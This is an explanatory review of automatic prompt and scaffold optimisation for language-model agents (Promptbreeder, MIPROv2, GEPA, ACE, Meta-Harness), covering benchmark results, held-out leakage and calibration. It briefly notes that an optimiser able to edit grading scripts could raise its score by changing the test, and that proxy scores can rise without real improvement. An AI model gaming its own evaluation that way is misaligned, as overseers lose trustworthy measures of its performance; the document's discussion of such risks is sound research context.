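# Automatic optimisation of prompts and scaffolds as self-improvement, and its effect on calibration and task performance

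## What is being improved when the model itself does not change

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters, called weights, which it learns in training and which stay fixed unless someone trains it again. Many organisations that build products on such a model cannot retrain it because they can only reach it through a paid interface, and others don't want to pay for retraining. They can still change the text the model receives and the software around it. Engineers first did this by hand, and many still do. Since about 2022, researchers have also automated the work. A language model drafts new instructions or code, and a program scores the result on a batch of tasks and keeps the better-scoring version. Researchers call this automatic prompt optimisation when only the instructions change, and describe the agents or harnesses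 as self-improving when the software changes too.

### The parts of the system

Suppose a help desk uses a language model, the *task model*, to sort customer questions. In a typical ticket from an appendix to *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), a login fails with error 401 after a password reset, and the model has to pick one of four labels: account support, technical support, billing or product support. The model's *prompt* is the text that accompanies the ticket: the instructions, the list of labels and sometimes a few solved examples. The effects of changing a prompt are hard to predict. In the same work, a revision replaced the label definitions with guidance on how to decide and tightened the output format. It raised routing accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on a dataset of IT tickets but lowered it by 0.3 points on a second dataset.

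The *scaffold*, which many papers call a harness, is the program around the model. At the help desk it might look up the customer's account, pass the record to the model, check that the answer is one of the four permitted labels, try again if it is not, and forward doubtful tickets to a person. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent (a model that acts through software) as the weights plus a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. On this definition, optimising a prompt is the smallest case of optimising a scaffold.

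Details of the scaffold unrelated to the model's knowledge can greatly affect performance. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) had four language models sort IT tickets into eight categories and limited each answer to 64 tokens, roughly 50 words. Adding solved examples to the prompt helped three of the models, but the fourth, a small version of Llama 3, lost 12.3 percentage points. It often began by describing what it was going to do and reached the limit before giving a label. A higher limit or an automatic retry might have recovered much of that loss without changing the model's weights.

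The *optimiser model* is the language model that proposes changes to the prompt or the rest of the scaffold. It can be the task model itself or a different model.

### The loop and its objective

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, ran such a loop on a task close to the help desk's, sorting queries to a digital assistant into three categories. They divided 1,050 labelled queries into 735 for training, 157 for validation and 158 for testing. GPT-4o served as the optimiser model for five different task models. Each round had five steps:

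1. Run: the task model labels five training queries under the current instruction.
2. Inspect failures: GPT-4o writes feedback on the results.
3. Propose: GPT-4o turns the feedback into a new instruction, the *candidate*.
4. Score: the task model labels 100 validation queries under the candidate.
5. Keep or reject: the candidate replaces the old instruction only if its score is higher.

After 24 rounds, Sadjoli and colleagues measured the surviving instruction on the 158 test queries. The largest gain was from 82.28% to 84.18%, or three more queries, and two of the five task models gained nothing. Chance could easily produce a gain of three queries, and they did not repeat the runs. On another task, extracting fields from delivery notes, the same procedure raised one model's score from 24.6% to 73.1%. Under the original prompt, that model had returned empty values where it should have filled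 them in. Another model's score for answering questions about company products fell from 68.2% to 64.9%. The potential gain seems to depend on how badly the starting prompt suits the model.

In symbols, write *M* for the task model, *c* for a candidate, and (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ) for *n* tasks with their right answers. If *s* is the score of a single answer, the loop looks for

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s\big(M(c, x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

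that is, the candidate with the highest average score, where *C* is the set of candidates that the optimiser model happened to write. Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques*, give almost the same formula with *C* as the set of all possible prompts. They point out that no search can cover that space, because the number of possible texts explodes with their length. Actual methods start from one or more seed prompts, generate variants, filter them by score and repeat, and nothing guarantees that the best prompt is among those they try.

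For scaffolds the formula is the same, except that *c* is a whole program. Inspecting failures is harder, since an agent may take dozens of actions before it fails. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, describe a way to tell whether the scaffold caused a failure. If the model's reasoning contains the right repair but the editing tool rejects its format, the scaffold needs work. If every tool call succeeds and every retry is still wrong in substance, the model is the limit, and the loop should propose no edit.

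### What the winning score measures

The *n* tasks in the formula are the *selection set*, the tasks whose scores decide which candidate stays. This set is often small. Sadjoli and colleagues scored candidates on 100 queries, so one more correct label was enough for a new instruction to replace the old one. The help desk wants a high expected score on next month's tickets. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, use separate symbols for the average over the training tasks and the expectation over all tasks of the kind, and treat the average as an approximation of the expectation. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, a widely cited prompt optimiser, likewise name held-out performance as the goal and return the candidate with the best average on a selection set.

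Checking the approximation requires a *held-out set*, which is a set of tasks used neither to propose candidates nor to choose among them. Some papers use the term more loosely. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that edits to the scaffold raised one model's pass rate on "held-out" command-line tasks from 40.5% to 61.9%. The optimiser model never saw detailed results from those tasks, but their scores helped decide which edits were kept. An edit was accepted only if the pass rate fell on neither half of the data and rose on at least one. The "held-out" tasks were therefore part of the selection set, and some of the 21-point gain may come from choosing edits that happened to score well on them.

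Average accuracy can also hide the errors a new prompt introduces. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports nine prompt-optimisation runs, seven of which raised test accuracy, and counts how many test items the new prompt fixed and how many it broke in each run. A net gain of two items could mean two fixes and no new errors, or twelve fixes and ten new errors. The difference matters to a help desk whose staff have learned which tickets the sorter gets wrong.

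The score *s* is a *proxy*, a measured quantity that stands in for the quality somebody wants, and it can change when that quality does not. One example in Sadjoli and colleagues is a school arithmetic problem about planting trees, with the answer 91. Under the original prompt, the model worked the problem correctly and ended with a sentence saying that 91 trees were left after 10 years. The grading program took the last number in the text, which was 10, and marked the answer wrong. The optimised prompt told the model to put the final answer prominently at the end, and the grader then found 91. The model's arithmetic was equally good both times, so the higher score did not reflect greater mathematical ability, though the change was harmless and useful to anyone whose software has to read the answer.

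### In what sense the system improves itself

Ren and colleagues reserve "self-improvement" for lasting changes that arise from the system's own runs. A model that notices a mistake and corrects it in its next reply has adapted, but the correction is lost when the conversation ends. If the same lesson is added to the standing instructions, every later task benefits. Spending more computation is also different from self-improvement. Bobadilla-Suarez (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, notes that picking the best of several agents' answers only reaches the best single agent's performance limit sooner.

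How far optimising prompts and scaffolds counts as self-improvement depends on which model writes the changes and how much of the loop can be rewritten. In the assistant-routing experiment, GPT-4o wrote the instructions for one of the task models, a much weaker open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o worked from the small model's failures, but its instructions could also have contained information that the small model lacked. A gain is therefore weak evidence of how much the small model could have improved on its own.

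In *Self-Harness*, a fixed model edits its own scaffold without help from a stronger model. It runs a set of tasks, a separate evaluation system groups its failures by cause, and the model uses these groups to write the edits. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, the accepted edits included checks for missing software before starting and a rule against repeating commands that had already failed. People still designed the method for grouping failures and the rule for accepting edits. Shah and Kathrotia judge that this kind of self-editing works when the task model is already a capable programmer, but that small models and agents outside coding still need an external optimiser.

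In a third arrangement, the system rewrites its own improvement procedure. STOP, the program of Zelikman and colleagues, began as a few lines of code that prompted a language model for improved versions of a program and returned the highest-scoring one. The researchers then had it improve its own code. On a puzzle about recovering a hidden rule from noisy strings of bits, one to three rounds of this raised average performance on new instances with GPT-4, but lowered it with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) does something similar with text alone, evolving the prompts for a task together with the prompts that mutate them. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further by extending the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, so that the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes changes form one editable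 program.

Zelikman and colleagues called their result "not full recursive self-improvement" because the language model did not change. *Hyperagents* includes a similar caveat that its gains come from fixed benchmarks and frozen models, and do not yet establish improvement that speeds itself up. The evaluation stayed fixed as well. *Dalek* (2026) reduces the field to a loop with three parts: what changes, who evaluates it and how a result persists. Most of the progress since 2023 has been in the first part, as the editable object grew from a prompt to the optimiser's code. Letting the optimiser edit the evaluation would be a different kind of step. Shah and Kathrotia want grading scripts and logs kept in read-only storage, because an optimiser that could edit them could raise its score by changing the test.

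### How this differs from retraining

Retraining changes the model's weights, and so its behaviour on every task. Ren and colleagues describe it as slower and more expensive than changing the scaffold, with stable and global effects. They describe scaffold changes as easier to undo and more tied to their context. A help desk can undo a prompt change by restoring the previous text file. Its staff can also read the new prompt, which they could not do with a billion altered weights. Optimising a prompt can also take fewer trial runs than retraining. Agrawal and colleagues report that the prompt optimiser GEPA beat GRPO, a common method of retraining by reinforcement, by 6% on average across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer runs.

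The weights set a limit, since a better prompt cannot supply a fact or skill that the model lacks unless the prompt itself contains it. It is harder to say where that limit lies. Bobadilla-Suarez hypothesises that a frozen model guarantees an eventual ceiling but not steady behaviour on the way there, because a rewritten scaffold enlarges the set of changes that the system can reach. If so, rules based only on whether a model's weights have changed would miss part of what matters. The evidence is thin so far. In 401 software-development sessions, the amount of code changed fell from one commit to the next, but programmers' work before AI tools shows the same pattern, so the cause cannot be determined from these data.

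### Two questions about the result

Whichever model does the rewriting, users of the optimised system need to know whether its measured performance also rises on new tasks and whether its stated confidence becomes more accurate.

The second property is *calibration*. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. If it rains on only half of those days, she is overconfident, even if she is good at telling wetter days from drier ones.

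To illustrate the costs of ticket sorting, Gupta assumes that a correct automatic routing costs 0, a human decision costs 1 and a wrong routing costs 5. Automatic routing is then worthwhile only if the label has at least an 80% chance of being right. With 24 solved examples in its prompt, GPT-4o-mini gave every ticket a confidence of 1.000 but was right on only 45.9% of them. A help desk that trusted this confidence would automate every ticket, at an average cost of about 2.7 per ticket, compared with 1 if people sorted them all.

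The objective in the formula above does not account for this. If *s* counts only correct labels, a prompt or scaffold that leads the model to write 1.000 beside every label scores the same as one that produces the same labels with confidence values that reflect the model's uncertainty. The search can therefore raise accuracy while the stated confidence stays as poorly calibrated as before or gets worse.

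## How prompts are rewritten and selected automatically

Prompt optimisers published since 2023 differ mainly in how much information about past failures the optimiser model is given when it writes a new prompt, and in how the surrounding program chooses which prompts to keep.

### Promptbreeder: variation and survival

Fernando and colleagues modelled Promptbreeder on biological evolution. The user supplies a one-line description of the task and a set of training questions with answers. Promptbreeder adds a list of general "thinking styles", such as thinking step by step, and a list of *mutation prompts*, which are instructions for rewriting an instruction. To start, it joins a random thinking style and a random mutation prompt to the task description, has the language model continue the text, and uses the continuation as a task prompt. Each member of the population has two task prompts,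 which the task model applies one after the other, and a mutation prompt that stays with them.

Selection works by tournament. The program draws two members, compares their accuracy on random batches of 100 training questions, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. If *P* is a winning task prompt and *M* its mutation prompt, the simplest mutation is

$$P' = \mathrm{LLM}(M + P)$$

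where + joins two pieces of text and LLM(·) is the model's reply. The mutation prompts evolve too, through *M*′ = LLM(*H* + *M*), where *H* is an instruction for rewriting mutation prompts. A mutation prompt has no score of its own. It survives if the task prompts that travel with it win their tournaments.

In this basic mutation, the optimiser model receives an old instruction and a request to change it, but none of the questions that were answered incorrectly. Its rewrites are therefore largely guesses, and selection has to find the ones that work better. One of the nine mutation types uses none of the existing prompts. It requests a list of 100 hints about the task and keeps the first.

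In Fernando and colleagues' tests on Google's PaLM 2-L, Promptbreeder beat every other method on all eight reasoning tests when the prompts included no solved examples. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it scored 83.9%, compared with 80.2% for an earlier optimiser called OPRO and 60.5% for the better of two published hand-written strategies. The winning GSM8K prompt was the word "SOLUTION" followed by a quotation mark. Someone studying the model's mistakes would be unlikely to arrive at that prompt, which suggests that part of the gain came from quirks in how a 2023 model reacted to wording.

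### MIPROv2: searching a fixed menu

Many applications call a model several times, for example once to write a search query and again to answer the question from the results. The score usually covers only the final answer, so it doesn't show which call needs a better prompt. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an optimiser called MIPRO to address this problem. A later version, MIPROv2, became the standard baseline.

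MIPRO generates all its candidate instructions and examples before it starts searching for a good combination. It first runs the program on training tasks and saves the runs that score well, using their inputs and outputs as solved examples for each call. The optimiser model then receives a summary of the data, a summary of the program and some of these examples, and writes several alternative instructions for each call. The configuration that Agrawal and colleagues later used had 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples per call, which makes 324 pairings for one call and over 100,000 combinations for a program with two.

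There are too many combinations to test them all, so MIPRO uses Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model estimates from past scores which choices tend to appear in high-scoring combinations, and proposes the next combination to try. Each trial runs on a small random batch of tasks. At intervals, MIPRO scores the combination with the best average so far on the full set of tasks. At the end, it returns the combination with the best full-set score.

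With Llama 3 8B, MIPRO beat the other optimisers on five of seven programs, by up to 13% in accuracy. The solved examples were often essential to the largest gains, while instructions mattered more for tasks with conditional rules. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues say the design's main weakness is that the search can only choose from existing candidates. If a trial exposes an error that none of the instructions addresses, the score drops, but the search does not write a better instruction.

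### GEPA: revision after reading the failures

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, writes new prompts throughout the search and bases each one on what just went wrong. Its inputs are a program with simple starting prompts, a set of tasks with answers, a score, and a feedback function that returns text along with the number. It reserves some of the tasks for selection and uses the others as training tasks. One round goes as follows:

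1. Choose a parent from the pool of prompts found so far.
2. Run the program with that prompt on a minibatch of training tasks (three in the published experiments), and record the *execution trace*, meaning the model's reasoning, tool calls and outputs at each step.
3. Collect the score and the written feedback for each task.
4. Give the optimiser model the current prompt, the traces and the feedback, and have it write a revised prompt. If the program has several prompts, GEPA revises them in turn.
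5. Run the revised prompt on the same minibatch and discard it unless the score goes up.
6. Score a prompt that passes on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.

In step 4, the optimiser model has a short standing instruction to infer a detailed description of the task, write down niche facts that the assistant may not have in future, and include any strategy that generalises. The resulting prompts can be long. In one question-answering program, the prompt for writing a second search query was a single sentence naming the input and output fields, and GEPA turned it into a page of advice. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, the advice is to name the region in the next query.

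The "Pareto" in the name refers to how step 1 chooses the parent. Suppose the pool holds three prompts and the selection set has three questions, each scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Prompt B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Prompt C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

For each question, GEPA lists the prompts with the highest score: A and C for question 1, A for question 2, and B for question 3. It then removes every prompt that another one *dominates*, meaning the other is at least as good on every question and better on at least one. A dominates C, so only A and B remain in the Pareto set. GEPA draws the next parent from this set at random, with odds proportional to the number of questions on which each prompt has the highest score, so A has a two-thirds chance and B one third. A search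 that always revised the prompt with the best average would never return to B, whose average is no better than C's. GEPA keeps B in the draw because B solves a question that A cannot, and a descendant of B might combine the strengths of both.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. Pareto selection raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always revising the current best prompt raised it by 6.1 points, and keeping the best four prompts raised it by 5.1.

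Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, logged a short GEPA run in which Claude Opus 4.8 optimised prompts for DeepSeek V4 Flash on competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. The one-line starting prompt scored 0.859 on 100 validation problems, on a scale that combines accuracy with format and reliability. The first revision added instructions to output only a boxed answer and to prefer exact values to decimals, and scored 0.868. A revision of that prompt added a convention for multiple-choice answers and scored 0.919. The next two proposals failed on their minibatches. The last proposal scored 0.912 and stayed in the Pareto set because it did best on some problems, but GEPA returned the prompt that scored 0.919.

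Scoring those four prompts on 100 problems each took 400 of the run's 445 evaluations. Agrawal and colleagues also report that validation takes most of GEPA's budget. In *Explore More, Validate Less*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) therefore build a pool of 100 prompts using only the minibatch test, which takes fewer evaluations, and then score 20 of them in full.

### The published comparison

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2 on Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, and with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, on Qwen3 8B only. They used six test sets. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and in HoVer the program must find the articles relevant to a claim. IFBench tests whether the output meets exact constraints. In PUPA, a trusted model must rewrite a private request before passing it to an untrusted model. AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math consist of mathematics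 problems. All figures are percentages on test data.

| Test set | Qwen3 8B: start | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GPT-4.1 mini: start | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
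| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

The 6% in the paper's summary is GEPA's average lead over GRPO, and the "up to 20%" refers to HotpotQA, where the table shows a lead of 19 points. GRPO scored 6 points higher than GEPA on AIME-2025. The claim of 35 times fewer runs comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs and GRPO used 24,000. The total budget is the fairer comparison, because a user can't know at run 678 whether a later prompt will be better. GEPA's searches took between 1,839 and 7,051 runs in total, roughly 3 to 13 times fewer than GRPO's.

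GEPA also beats MIPROv2, by an average of about 7 points on each model in the table, although the summary reports a lead of more than 10%. The lead exceeds 10 points in four of the twelve comparisons. It is largest, at 12 points, on AIME-2025 with Qwen3 8B, partly because MIPROv2 made the model worse than it was at the start. AIME-2025 has only 30 problems, and the model attempted each five times, so 12 points amount to fewer than four problems. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single result, because GEPA was ahead in all twelve comparisons and both methods had nearly the same number of runs. GEPA's prompts were also up to 9.2 times shorter, because MIPROv2 fills its prompts with solved examples.

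### Why written feedback can help

GRPO and MIPROv2 learn only from scores. If a program answers three HotpotQA questions and each answer is marked right or wrong, the average score can take only four values. Written feedback on the same questions lists the articles that the search failed to find at each step. An optimiser model can turn that list into advice about searching, whereas a method that uses only scores has to try many variants to discover which ones help.

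Feedback can also give the optimiser outside knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to improve code for a specialised AMD chip. When the compiler reported an error, the feedback function looked up the relevant pages of the technical manuals and passed them to the optimiser model. With GPT-4o, average use of the chip's vector hardware was 30.5%, compared with 4.3% for an agent that corrected its own code up to ten times. GEPA searched on the same programs it was scored on, so the experiment shows that the feedback helps search but does not test whether the prompts work on new programs.

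The benefit of textual feedback is harder to isolate than the comparison with MIPROv2 suggests. Agrawal and colleagues gave much the same feedback to TextGrad and Trace, two other optimisers that can use text. On GPT-4.1 mini, these averaged 59.1% and 56.3%, close to the 58.7% of MIPROv2, which used only scores. Textual feedback alone was evidently not enough to produce GEPA's advantage. Given how much the Pareto rule added in the experiment with Qwen3 8B, much of that advantage probably comes from combining informative feedback with a search that preserves variety.

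*Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) compared numerical and written feedback for optimising prompts that remove personal details from text. On one dataset, GEPA improved quickly with simple numerical feedback and levelled off near 0.62. With detailed written feedback, it reached about the same level more slowly. A run that switched from numerical to written feedback reached about 0.70. On another dataset, written feedback alone reached about 0.56, compared with 0.69 for numerical feedback alone, and the combination again did best.

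Text helps only if the optimiser model draws the right conclusion from it. *BenchTrace* (2026) measured whether agents avoid a past failure after reflecting on it. Agents avoided it significantly more often if they had noticed the failure, located the faulty step and explained it correctly. Locating the right step by itself was, if anything, associated with less success, apparently because knowing where something went wrong without knowing why can mislead. As a remedy, *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (2026) proposes showing the optimiser model failures next to successes on similar tasks, so that it can work out what separates them and which behaviour an edit has to preserve.

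### ACE: a playbook that grows

Promptbreeder and GEPA replace a whole prompt with a new version. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, argue that this destroys knowledge once a prompt gets long. Their example comes from Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which a model rewrites its accumulated notes after each task. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens (word fragments) long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes.

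Their alternative, ACE, keeps a list of short items called a playbook. Each item holds one strategy, fact or common mistake, with an identifier and two counters for how often it helped or harmed. The method has three roles, and the same language model can play all of them. The Generator attempts a task with the current playbook and marks which items were useful or misleading. The Reflector extracts lessons from the attempt and its outcome. The Curator turns the lessons into a few new or amended items, and ordinary code merges these into the list and removes near-duplicates. Unlike GEPA, ACE does not compare whole prompts against each other. A lesson doesn't have to raise a validation score before it enters the playbook, so the method depends heavily on the quality of the lessons.

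On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% with its ordinary prompt, 46.4% after GEPA and 59.4% after ACE. ACE needed 357 runs, compared with 1,434 for GEPA. On two financial tests, the average rose from 69.1% to 70.9% with MIPROv2, 72.5% with GEPA and 81.9% with ACE. These tasks involve many specific rules, which suits a playbook. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that HotpotQA often benefits more from concise instructions.

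The results also depend on reliable feedback. ACE kept most of its gain on AppWorld when the Reflector had no access to the correct answers, because code that crashes still provides feedback. Labelling items in financial reports provides no such feedback, and accuracy on that task fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when ACE updated its playbook during the test without the correct answers.

### What newer models gain

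The gains with more recent models are smaller and less consistent. Zhou and Cheng ran GEPA on Qwen3.5-9B and the older Llama 3.1 8B, using each model as its own optimiser. GEPA raised the score in five of the ten combinations of model and test set. Qwen's average over the five test sets rose from 41.4% to 43.0%, but only because its HotpotQA score rose by 10 points; its average over the other four fell by half a point. MIPROv2 lowered Qwen's average to 40.9%, but on Llama it averaged 22.6%, compared with 21.3% for GEPA. These runs may not show GEPA at its best, because Zhou and Cheng were promoting their own method, which did better than both, and did not give each method the same total computation.

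Giummarra and colleagues, who had no rival method to promote, found no gain from GEPA on HotpotQA. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the change in score was small enough to be due to chance. With Qwen3.8-27B, GEPA returned the starting prompt unchanged. Much of the discrepancy with Agrawal and colleagues' result is probably due to differences in the task. In Agrawal and colleagues' program, the model has to write search queries, and the feedback names the articles it missed. Giummarra and colleagues supplied ten paragraphs with each question, including the two needed to answer it. Both models already did well with a one-line prompt, and a longer handwritten prompt made them slightly worse.

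The same researchers measured clear improvements on MATH-500, from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. As with the tree-planting problem, some of the improvement came from giving answers in the form the grader expects. The DeepSeek prompt dealt largely with boxing answers, exact values and multiple-choice letters. Hand-written prompts raised scores by about half as much, or less.

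In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested six optimisers on eight models, most of them recent. They used 559 chess puzzles for optimisation and another 559 for testing, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the optimiser model wherever a method needed one. Optimisation raised the score, left it unchanged or lowered it, depending on the method and the model. Each optimiser ran with its recommended settings, so their budgets differed.

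*Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026) tested seven small models on a task similar to the help desk's, in which the model sends each query to the right place and rejects those that belong nowhere. Adding solved examples to the prompt gave the best result for four of the models. GEPA was not the best method for any of them.

The gain can still be very large if the starting prompt leaves a lot of room for improvement. Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026), in *RLPE*, had the open model gpt-oss-20b plan how to stack blocks in as few moves as possible. It succeeded about 5% of the time with the benchmark's own prompt and 50.8% of the time with one from GEPA, which used GPT-5.6 Sol as the optimiser model. Most of that gain did not require a long search, since prompts that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in one go after reading ten attempts averaged 43.5%.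 Prompts that Claude Opus 5 wrote in the same way averaged 58.1%, without any selection among candidates. On two other benchmarks, a 9-billion-parameter model that Singhal and colleagues had trained specifically to write prompts beat GEPA. How well the optimiser model writes prompts can therefore matter more than how the program searches.

### Where the search stalls

GEPA learns from errors, which become scarcer as the prompt improves. If the task model answers a fraction *p* of the training tasks correctly, a minibatch of *b* tasks contains no error with probability *p*ᵇ. For three tasks, that is 12.5% at an accuracy of 50%, but 73% at 90%. Zhou and Cheng point out that such a round uses up runs and produces no revision. They sample 15 tasks at once and include at least one failure in every minibatch. The final choice between candidates with similar scores is also noisy when the selection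 set is small, a problem that *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines in runs of GEPA and MIPROv2.

The search can also start from a prompt that is hard to improve by small steps. In the routing experiments, GEPA began with a prompt that already contained well-chosen examples, and it rarely found a better wording within its budget. Similarly, when Singhal and colleagues asked models to revise their own prompts after seeing fresh attempts, only a small model whose first prompts had been weak gained more than 3 points on any benchmark.

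Prompts are harder to revise for several goals at once. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) reports that Darshan and Divekar (2026) used several criteria to optimise prompts for judge models, which grade other models' outputs. In 6 of 10 configurations, the optimised prompt was no better than the initial one. Darshan and Divekar attributed this to diluted feedback and to instructions that interfered with one another.

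Some of the text that optimisers add to a prompt is too specific to be useful elsewhere. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt for a command-line agent grew from 5 lines to 103 after one group of tasks and to 195 after another. The added text consisted of lessons named after individual tasks, and lessons that had helped on earlier tasks hurt performance on later ones. The evidence on transfer between models is mixed. Prompts that Agrawal and colleagues evolved on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9 points. But *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that prompts evolved on DeepSeek-V3.2 were rarely the best choice for other models, and that hand-written prompts did better on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

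The task model's ability also limits how much prompt optimisation can help. *HALLMARK* (2026) used GEPA to improve Claude Haiku 4.5 at spotting faulty citations. The new prompt worked better on test data the optimiser had not seen, but Haiku still fell short of larger models using the default prompt.

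## How scaffold code is rewritten automatically

Code can prevent an agent from finishing until it has tested its work, whereas a prompt can only ask it to. Shah and Kathrotia tried both approaches on 40 held-out bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems in Python projects. Their starting scaffold, 142 lines of Python around Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved two. When the optimiser model could only add written rules, its first rule forbade the agent to finish with an empty or untested change. The agent then solved one problem, and on one of the two projects, the share of runs that stopped without a tested change rose from 15% to 30%. When the optimiser could edit the code, it wrote a check that blocks the exit until the agent has changed a file, the changed files compile and a test run has succeeded. With that check and two other edits, the agent solved 16.

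### What becomes editable

Shah and Kathrotia divide a scaffold into four parts. In the code-editing condition, the optimiser model proposed an edit to one part at a time, and results on a separate set of validation tasks determined whether the edit was kept.

| Part | What it controls | Proposed edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | How much of the earlier history the model sees | Shorten tool outputs more than two turns old; show the number of turns and edits so far | Accepted |
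| Tools | Which actions the model can take and how it sees their results | Open files in sections; cut long command output; block an empty submission | Accepted |
| Control flow | Turn limits, loops and hand-offs to other agents | Raise the limit from 12 turns to 18 | Rejected |
| Checks and retries | What has to be true before a run ends, and what happens if it isn't | Require a changed file, clean compilation and a successful test run | Accepted |

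With the higher turn limit, the scaffold solved more of the development tasks that the optimiser model had seen, but it solved fewer validation tasks and exceeded a token cap, so the step-by-step search rejected the change. This rejection helped keep token use low. When the optimiser model rewrote all four parts at once without validation, it raised the limit to 28 turns and left recent outputs at full length. That scaffold solved 17 problems, one more than the step-by-step version, but used about 452,000 tokens per problem instead of 47,000. However, the step-by-step search needed 100 trial runs, compared with 24 for the all-at-once rewrite.

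### One edit, from failure log to new code

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a search log that shows how an optimiser model uses failures to write code. The tasks came from TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long jobs that an agent completes by typing commands. The optimiser, Claude Opus 4.6 working through the coding tool Claude Code, began with Terminus-KIRA, a strong human-written scaffold that passed 64.4% of runs in this search.

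In the first round, the optimiser model found fragments of an internal marker in the text sent to the task model. It hypothesised that these fragments made the task model reply endlessly without acting. It removed them and added code to break such loops, but it also rewrote the prompt to ask for a clean-up at the end. The pass rate fell to 58.9%. In the second round, it found agents that had solved a task early and then spent 15 to 40 more steps checking it, because every check cancelled their declaration that they were done. It removed the confirmation step but kept the new prompt, and the pass rate fell to 57.8%.

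The optimiser model then compared the two failed versions. Their code changes differed, but both used the clean-up prompt, and the model attributed the failures to agents deleting files they still needed. It restored the old prompt and kept the first round's code changes, which brought the pass rate back to 63.3%. Three more attempts to change the completion logic, the prompt or the waiting time also lowered the pass rate.

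In the seventh round, it left all the existing behaviour alone and added information before the agent's first step. A new function runs one shell command and puts the output into the opening prompt. The output lists the working directory, up to 20 of the files in it, the installed programming languages and package managers, and the available memory. If the command fails or takes longer than 15 seconds, the agent starts without it. The change took about 80 lines and produced the best version of the run. It saves the two to four turns that agents usually spend finding out what is installed. The final scaffold did better than Terminus-KIRA on 7 of the 89 tasks, typically ones that needed specialised software.

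The diagnosis about the prompt is plausible but less certain than it appears in the log. The scores are all multiples of 1/90, so each version probably had about 90 runs. With so few runs, chance alone can move a pass rate by several points.

Access to the full logs seems to help. In a separate experiment on text classification, Lee and colleagues varied what the optimiser model could read. When it could read only code and scores, its best scaffold reached 41.3% on the search tasks. Adding written summaries of the runs gave 38.7%, and giving it the raw execution traces gave 56.7%. The traces are too long to fit in a prompt, so the optimiser model searches them with ordinary file commands. In the TerminalBench-2 search, it opened a median of 82 files per round.

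### Patching one version or keeping many

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) writes out the common loop in ten lines. Let *A* be an archive of scaffolds with their scores, φ a rule that selects what the optimiser sees, and Π the *improver*, meaning the optimiser model together with its own instructions and tools. Round *t* is then

$$f_t \sim \Pi(\cdot \mid \phi(A)), \qquad s_t = \mathrm{eval}(f_t), \qquad A \leftarrow A \cup \{(f_t, s_t)\}$$

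The improver looks at part of the archive and writes a new scaffold *f*. A program then scores *f*, and both the scaffold and its score go into the archive.

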